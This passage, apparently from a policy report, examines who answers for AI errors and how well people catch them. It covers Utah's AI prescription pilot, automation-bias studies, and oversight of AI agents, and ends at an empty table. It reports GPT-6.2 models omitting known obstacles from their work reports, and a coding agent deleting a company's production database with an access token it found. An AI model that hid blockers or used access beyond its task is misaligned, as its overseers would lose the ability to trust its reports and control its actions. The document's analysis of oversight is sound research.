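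The first phase originally covered 250 patients in total. The state later changed this to 250 for each group of medicines, so that experience with blood-pressure pills wouldn't count towards antidepressants. One of the company's founders told Fortune (2026) that it would sample 10% of renewals after the first 250, which leaves out the full review that the agreement requires in the second phase.

The pharmacist provides another check. The software's renewals are labeled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. But the pharmacist sees much less of the patient's history than a doctor normally would, and isn't a party to the agreement that relies on this check.

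### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

For the patient, this comes close to a provider-answerable service. The patient must answer the questions truthfully but doesn't have to judge whether the renewal is safe. The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and lets injured patients pursue any legal remedy against it. The state office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms, and must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Doctronic says it has such a policy. A patient in Utah therefore has much better protection than the owner of the building firm, whose claim against OpenAI has a low cap.

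Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, which the state presents as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for it. But under the agreement, the state licensing division will not discipline a physician who was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. That is fair to the physician, who can't catch an error in a request they never see. It also means that the physician named on the label neither checked the prescription nor would be disciplined for an error in it.

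Utah can still end the pilot, and the patient can still sue. Health law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is unclear whether the company would bear the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally bears. Courts have not settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Insurance helps only if the patient can establish that someone is liable.

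Federal law adds uncertainty. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The exemption for software that advises health professionals might not cover Doctronic, because its software deals directly with patients.

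### What the pilot has found so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

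Doctronic publicly cites a 97% rate of agreement with doctors, which counts a case as agreement even when one of two doctors had doubts. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. Still, about 3% of the recommended renewals satisfied neither doctor. If that rate continued into the third phase, 1,000 renewals would include about 30 such cases, and a 10% sample would be expected to include about three of them.

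The physicians also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient didn't know that their kidneys were getting worse, the physician might see nothing wrong. The agreement rate can't measure such errors. In May the state's AI office published a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which might reveal some of these errors.

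The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, and the reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. That would save physicians' time, but the system could then approve some requests that it was right to refer.

About three months into the pilot, the state said neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Doctronic rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. There was not yet strong evidence of benefits. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed the cases, and the state has since started an independent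 evaluation.

The pilot is also small. Nonalgorithmic cites company data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal earlier in the year, though the two figures may differ in what they count, such as requests that patients abandoned. If only completed requests count towards the first phase, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250. A serious harm that occurs once in several thousand renewals may well not have appeared yet.

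Doctors' organisations objected early. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the state replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). The board wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately and said it had learned of it only after the service was live. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition, and that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to use independently. The ACP's first point is strongest for patients who would otherwise have seen a doctor, and weaker for those whose clinic would have renewed the prescription without speaking to them, which Doctronic says is common.

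The state has since set up a working group with the board and expanded the program. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Pilots in which an AI recommends new treatment, such as one for mild acne, start under stricter rules than Doctronic's did. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a rule that should have stopped it.

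The medical boards' policy of holding the doctor responsible doesn't fit a prescription that no doctor has seen. An FSMB working group is drafting recommendations for AI tools that do clinical work with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026).

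## How well do people catch the errors of an AI they are told to check?

Contracts, court rules and licensing boards give people the job of finding an AI's mistakes, mostly without regard to how many they will find. Researchers have measured how well people do this by planting errors in a machine's advice and counting the ones its users fail to catch. In most of the experiments below, people missed or accepted at least a third of the errors. Making people accountable has reduced that share only under fairly specific conditions.

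### Acting on wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the basic problem. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Earlier research on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Watching also gives operators little practice at the job, so their skill fades before they need it. And if a machine has the job because it decides better than a person, the person asked to check it has no good way to judge its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

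Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives a more recent example. When the autothrottle of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 malfunctioned in 2021, the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could no longer recover the aircraft.

In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues named this tendency automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes their definition, in which people let the machine's output, or lack of output, replace their own careful check. This leads to commission errors, in which people follow the machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not report it.

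The owner of the building firm would make a commission error by approving the agent's draft payment for the timber merchant's second bill because the draft looks in order. The owner would make an omission error by letting the payment go out because no warning appeared on the screen. Review before effect mostly exposes the owner to commission errors, and supervision mostly to omission errors.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that appears to be the one she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

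In six of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the instruction in an average of 3.92 of them (65%).

The aid was still useful overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A company that measured only average performance would have concluded that the aid worked, without noticing that its users had become much worse at catching the events it missed. The students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, so they were not simply trusting it too much.

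Skitka then tested whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. She asked 70 students to imagine a flight on which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told them how reliable each source was, and they mostly followed the more reliable one, with no general preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges, rather than checked them and rejected what they showed. If so, an approval screen that puts the timber merchant's earlier invoice beside the new one would help the owner more than another reminder to be careful.

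### Experience helps radiologists, but not enough

Professionals might be expected to do better than students. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the radiologists rated the images correctly:

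| Radiologist's experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that never tested its radiologists on wrong suggestions could not tell which of them would catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, which the radiologists thought came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is a high error rate for a medical product.

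People may miss an AI's errors more because they are receiving advice than because the advice comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

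### Doctors and wrong answers from language models

Unlike a rating on a scale, a language model's advice comes with fluent reasons. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 doctors worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%, even though all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI.

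That trial had no group working without AI, so the gap measures how much worse people did with wrong advice than with right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

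Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. But that average hides a very large difference, depending on whether the doctor thought that at least one source supported the assistant:

| Situation | A source seemed to support the assistant | No source did |
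|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, assistant right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, assistant wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the sources. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought a source supported the assistant, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. But when the assistant was wrong, the sources made doctors much more likely to accept its answer. This is a difficulty for the FDA's exemption for advisory software, which depends on doctors being able to review the basis of a recommendation, because reviewing it can make them easier to mislead.

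The last row of the table covers only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not control which answers had convincing sources. A doctor who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

Two pathology studies from 2026 report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because of how the researchers calculated them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. The 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right and there was no error to catch. Time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned correct judgements, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

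In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120, pathologists became less accurate by adopting its error. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the AI's errors, and someone with a detection duty needs the second figure. It is still far lower than in the mammogram study, possibly because the AI was rarely wrong and its errors may have been easier to see on the slide.

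### Teachers, lawyers, programmers and the general public

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts caught errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors, so a review that catches large errors is still likely to miss small ones.

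*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is relevant to decision on request, in which the agent asks a person about cases it is unsure of. People answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. If an agent asks "Is this a new bill?" and adds that it thinks so, its guess may make the person's answer less reliable.

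Trials with lawyers are scarcer. In a 2025 experiment by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, upper-level law students who used OpenAI's o1-preview model worked faster on most tasks but left some invented material in their work. Students who used a legal research product left in about as much invented material as students who worked without AI. This suggests that a better tool can let fewer errors reach the client even if the user checks no more carefully.

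*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research finding that developers skip critical review of AI-written code and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. In a 2023 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Neither result shows what share of an agent's bugs human reviewers will find.

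### Does making people accountable help them catch more?

A classification based on responsibility would be more useful if assigning a duty also made people better at it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000, again with the flight simulator, by telling some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit.

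*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) reports, however, that assigning accountability to professional airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found the same link in both students and pilots. The link may not be causal, since a conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check the instruments. Pilots may also already feel accountable before an experiment, which could explain why assigning accountability made little difference.

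Simply telling people to check has helped less. In another experiment from her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students one of three instructions about the automated aid. She told the first group that they *could* verify its directions, and the second that they *must*. The third group also had to verify everything, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better than the first. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen message.

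The second instruction is close to one in Anthropic's consumer terms, which tell users not to rely on any output or action without independently confirming it. On this evidence, such an instruction makes clear who is at fault for an error but probably does little to prevent errors.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with people choosing job applicants from an AI-based dashboard. Participants told that they were responsible for the decision did not check more or choose better applicants than those given only general information. Participants told that the system could make errors did check more on some measures and felt better about their decisions, but they did not choose better applicants either.

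How a company describes its AI can also affect who feels responsible for checking it. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. The documents were identical, but some managers thought they came from an AI tool, some from a colleague called Alex, and some from an AI team member called Alex-3. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports no statistically significant differences between the groups across the whole sample. But managers whose companies already had AI "employees" monitored Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the unnamed tool's, and relied more on someone else to review it.

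BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) makes the stronger claim that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was called an "employee", without limiting this to any group. The MIT account is safer to rely on. Wiles's explanation, in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, is that people read a ChatGPT draft of their own email because "it has my name at the bottom", but assume their employer wouldn't have given them a bad AI colleague.

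In the control group, 98% of managers asked for a second review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost.

Accountability therefore seems to help when people know beforehand that they will have to explain the accuracy of their own decisions. A lawyer signing a brief is in roughly that position, because a judge may ask how the citations got there. The owner of the building firm would lose money on a wrong payment but wouldn't have to justify approving it to anyone. The prospect of that loss is also a reason to be careful, but the experiments didn't test it, so they don't show how well liability would work.

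People's sense of responsibility does not necessarily match how much they can control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI system let them choose from all six possible actions or only four, two or one. People with one option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than people with all six did.

### What improves checking, and by how much

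Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews. But it doesn't eliminate the problem. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the assistant was wrong. It also takes a lot of work, since an owner who has to look up and classify each bill before seeing the agent's draft has done most of the agent's job. Htin suggests it for decisions that justify the effort, for example by having judges write down their reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score.

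Marking doubtful answers has produced one of the clearer gains. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

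The traffic light worked by averaging the ratings of three models from different families, so it did not rely on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answers. A model's own confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. When *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI systems on Indian contract law, Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence 31.7% of the time, and it rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

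An AI's explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, but they can also increase it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians pictures of what the AI had based its advice on did not remove the effect.

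The training that worked for Skitka's students cut commission errors by about a third, from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. General training about AI may do less, given that the doctors in the first ChatGPT trial had taken a 20-hour course. People may also learn to check more after running into errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had repeatedly met fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who never had. But these are self-reports, and more careful students may find more fabrications. Seeing a failure does not always make people more cautious. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which everyone followed a robot during a simulated fire, although it had malfunctioned earlier.

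People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Seeded errors, which an organisation plants on purpose to keep its checkers alert, address this problem. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses. Airports use the same idea when they project fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

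Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, and Qazi's doctors saw them in three of six. A good invoice agent might make only one mistake in several hundred bills, so its owner could well miss a larger share of its mistakes than those doctors did. The language models in these trials are also older than those on sale in late 2026. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

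Adding a second person is a common remedy, but in Skitka's experiment two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. The pairs shared one screen, and the second person also had multiplication problems to do. The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric matches separately, which should work better because neither can assume that the other has looked.

### Is a human check still worth having?

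People who check an AI's work do remove errors, sometimes many. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the study behind those figures, professional transcriptionists corrected each note before the doctor signed it, so the reduction was partly due to people whose whole job was to find mistakes. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the review.

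A person can also make the result worse by overruling an AI that was right. On the questions that three of Chanda's doctors rated, the assistant alone was right about 87% of the time, while doctors using it were right 82.6% of the time across the whole study, a slightly different set of questions. *AI Consilium* also reports that doctors using an AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone in a 2025 trial of treatment decisions or a 2026 trial of diagnosis. An organisation that wants its reviewers to improve accuracy has to find out whether they overrule the AI in the right cases.

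There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't, and found no sign that doctors were copying the AI's content. However, this doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, reached a harsher conclusion in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed software look safe to use and shifting the blame from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that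 the public should be able to review and reject that case.

Johann Laux accepts much of this evidence but tries to design better oversight. He proposes building distrust of the overseers into the institution, for example by having several people decide together and give reasons. *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, offers another partial answer by arguing that correcting errors is only one of the jobs a person in the process may have. A benefits officer who misses most of an algorithm's mistakes can still explain a decision to the person it affects and hear their objection.

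Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too broad for the evidence above. Chanda's doctors kept 23 of 25 right answers when the assistant's sources did not seem to support its advice, but only 8 of 23 when the sources looked good. A policy that requires a doctor to review the output treats the two situations alike. Green's demand for evidence is easier to defend. An agency, or a firm buying an agent, can plant 50 known errors in a month's work, count how many its staff find, and use the result to decide whether to make them responsible for the rest.

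## Can the user of an agent keep up with what it does?

In most experiments on human checking, people check one answer at a time, such as a rating for a mammogram. The user of an agent has to check a chain of actions, and may see only the last one. If the building firm's agent takes five steps to pay a bill, and each step goes wrong once in 500 times, about 1% of payments will contain an error.

Porter and colleagues argued that a duty has to be practically achievable. An agent's user must therefore know about the duty, see what the agent did, have the skill and the time to judge it, and still be able to stop or undo it. All five conditions are necessary, since extra time doesn't help a user catch an error that the agent's report leaves out.

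### Knowing about the duty

Providers assign the duty mainly in their terms of service, which very few people read. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) had 543 people sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and 93% agreed to them. The terms let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and took the user's first-born child as payment. Nearly all participants (98%) missed these clauses. In a later study, 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another body part, according to York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022).

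People may read more carefully before they let software spend their money than before they join a free social network, but neither study tested that. An agent's user also has more to read, because each connected service has its own terms. Five sets as long as NameDrop's would take at least 75 minutes to read, and the user would have to read again whenever a company changed its terms.

A notice in the product would reach more users. For example, the approval screen could display a note that the agent does not look for duplicates. The owner would then know to check for them, which would make the note more useful than a general instruction to check everything. Such an instruction did little for the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

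### Seeing what the agent did

Users mostly learn what an agent did from its own report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats the card's summary that the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", so information the models had didn't reach the user.

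Suppose the building firm's agent can't open the folder of paid invoices. It pays the timber merchant's second bill and reports that it has processed twelve invoices. The owner could read the whole report without learning that the agent never searched for duplicates.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. That fix is easy, but it makes what users can see depend on instructions that someone else wrote. A company that builds an invoice agent on the same model may have to write its own instructions, and its customers would have trouble telling whether it had done so.

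Users can also miss a failure that happens in front of them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed their computer's security settings or their own mistakes.

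Manus, by contrast, produced a detailed log of its work, but the text was so dense and uniform that users struggled to pick out the important steps. One called it "almost an overwhelming amount of information". Some participants wanted regular updates and others wanted only the final result, so no single log would have suited them all.

### Having the skill to judge it

The participants in that study often used chatbots but had never used an agent, and they sometimes could not follow how the agents worked. Manus built slides in HTML, the code behind web pages, which surprised a participant who had expected ordinary presentation software. Someone who can judge a slide may be unable to judge the code that produces it. When Operator prompted users to "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. Decision on request depends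 on the user understanding the agent's request.

Users did better with finished work on familiar subjects. One noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist. But users who noticed a fault didn't always get it fixed, and several thought it would be quicker to start again than to get the agent to correct its work.

Even so, participants gave the agents average scores of between 70 and 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, depending on the agent and the task. A company that surveyed its customers' satisfaction could therefore miss the problem. Shome and colleagues studied beginners doing simple tasks with 2025 products, so more experienced users, or people using newer products, may have fewer of these difficulties. They also planted no errors, so the study doesn't measure how often users notice an agent's mistakes.

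The same difficulty is greater for people who use AI for legal problems without a lawyer, because they may not know where to look up a case, whereas a lawyer would. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts of such use on Reddit and 5,341 reactions to them. A minority of users compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users to assess the advice before acting on it. Most accounts didn't mention any checking, though some of those users may have checked without saying so. The paper concludes that the work of checking falls to "those least equipped to bear it".

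The building firm's owner can keep up with some of what the agent does, but not all of it. The owner knows what timber costs and which sites needed it, so can judge a payment. But if the agent matches bills to suppliers with a short program it wrote, the owner probably can't judge the program.

### Having the time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which the company published in August 2026, reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that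 they give more thought to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones. Many users skipped the small decisions altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode without permission prompts.

Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A separate AI classifier, which judges each action before it takes effect, blocked 89% of the same commands.

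| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Requiring both checks would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. An organisation that keeps the person as a backup to the classifier would gain very little from prompts like these.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic offers some weaker evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose their own settings, and the two groups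 may have been doing different kinds of work.

On 14 August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The agent now goes ahead with actions that the classifier classifies as safe. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session it returns to manual approvals. Users therefore supervise most actions, with an automated check in between, instead of reviewing them before they take effect, and they decide on a few when the agent asks. In its consumer terms, Anthropic still tells subscribers to confirm every action, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may review those changes better than the testers did if the agent interrupts them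 less often.

Teams also run short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI, which the company reached in ten months. Output was counted in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they join the product. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many to review, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

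| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled. There seems to have been a limit to how much attention reviewers could give, and the company handled more changes than that limit allowed by sending more of them through automated review and approval.

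It's not clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and service failures, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. The earlier human reviews may also have been catching little.

Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs, but weighting the analysis by contributor removed that gap. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows the strongest signs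 of automation, the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so agents don't explain the whole difference.

Most reviewers now use AI to help them keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. The study found no evidence that this removes the problem of volume. This may be partly because AI reviewers add comments of their own, which 89% of developers said they checked for validity.

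### Being able to stop or undo it

The user's attention made no difference when an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, and the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that its task involved a test environment, not the live system. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, that the company had created for managing web domains.

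The fullest technical account is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, from Railway, the company that hosted the database. It explains that the agent used the token to send a delete command straight to Railway's programming interface, which carried it out at once with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same data from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but that safeguard didn't cover software, which acts much faster.

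The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious, and Crane says he had no warning of how much the token could access. Their agreement on this point is more persuasive because both men represent companies with a reputation to protect.

PocketOS got its data back. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway kept separate disaster-recovery copies at another site and restored the database. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software, and delayed the deletion of backups too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets Railway's post as accepting some of the blame. Crane could have limited the token's access in advance, but once the command had gone out, only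 Railway, which was neither the agent's user nor its provider, could reverse it.

If the building firm's payments had a similar two-day delay, an owner who checked the list every evening could stop the second payment to the timber merchant, but suppliers would wait longer for their money.

### What checking costs the building firm

The owner can estimate whether checking the agent's payments is worth the effort. Suppose the agent makes n payments, a share e of them are wrong, and the owner notices a share d of the errors. If each check takes time t, a full review takes n × t and misses n × e × (1 − d) errors.

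Suppose the firm makes 500 payments a year and 1% of them are wrong. The owner spends two minutes on each check and notices 60% of the errors, which is towards the upper end of what the experiments found. An owner who checks every payment then misses 500 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 2 errors a year and spends 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, on the checks.

The owner could instead check a random tenth of the payments, or only those above $1,000. Suppose 100 payments are above that amount and average $2,800, while the other 400 average $300. Suppose also that errors are equally likely in both groups, the firm never recovers a wrong payment, and the owner's time is worth $60 an hour.

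| What the owner checks | Time per year | Errors missed | Money lost | Losses plus time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
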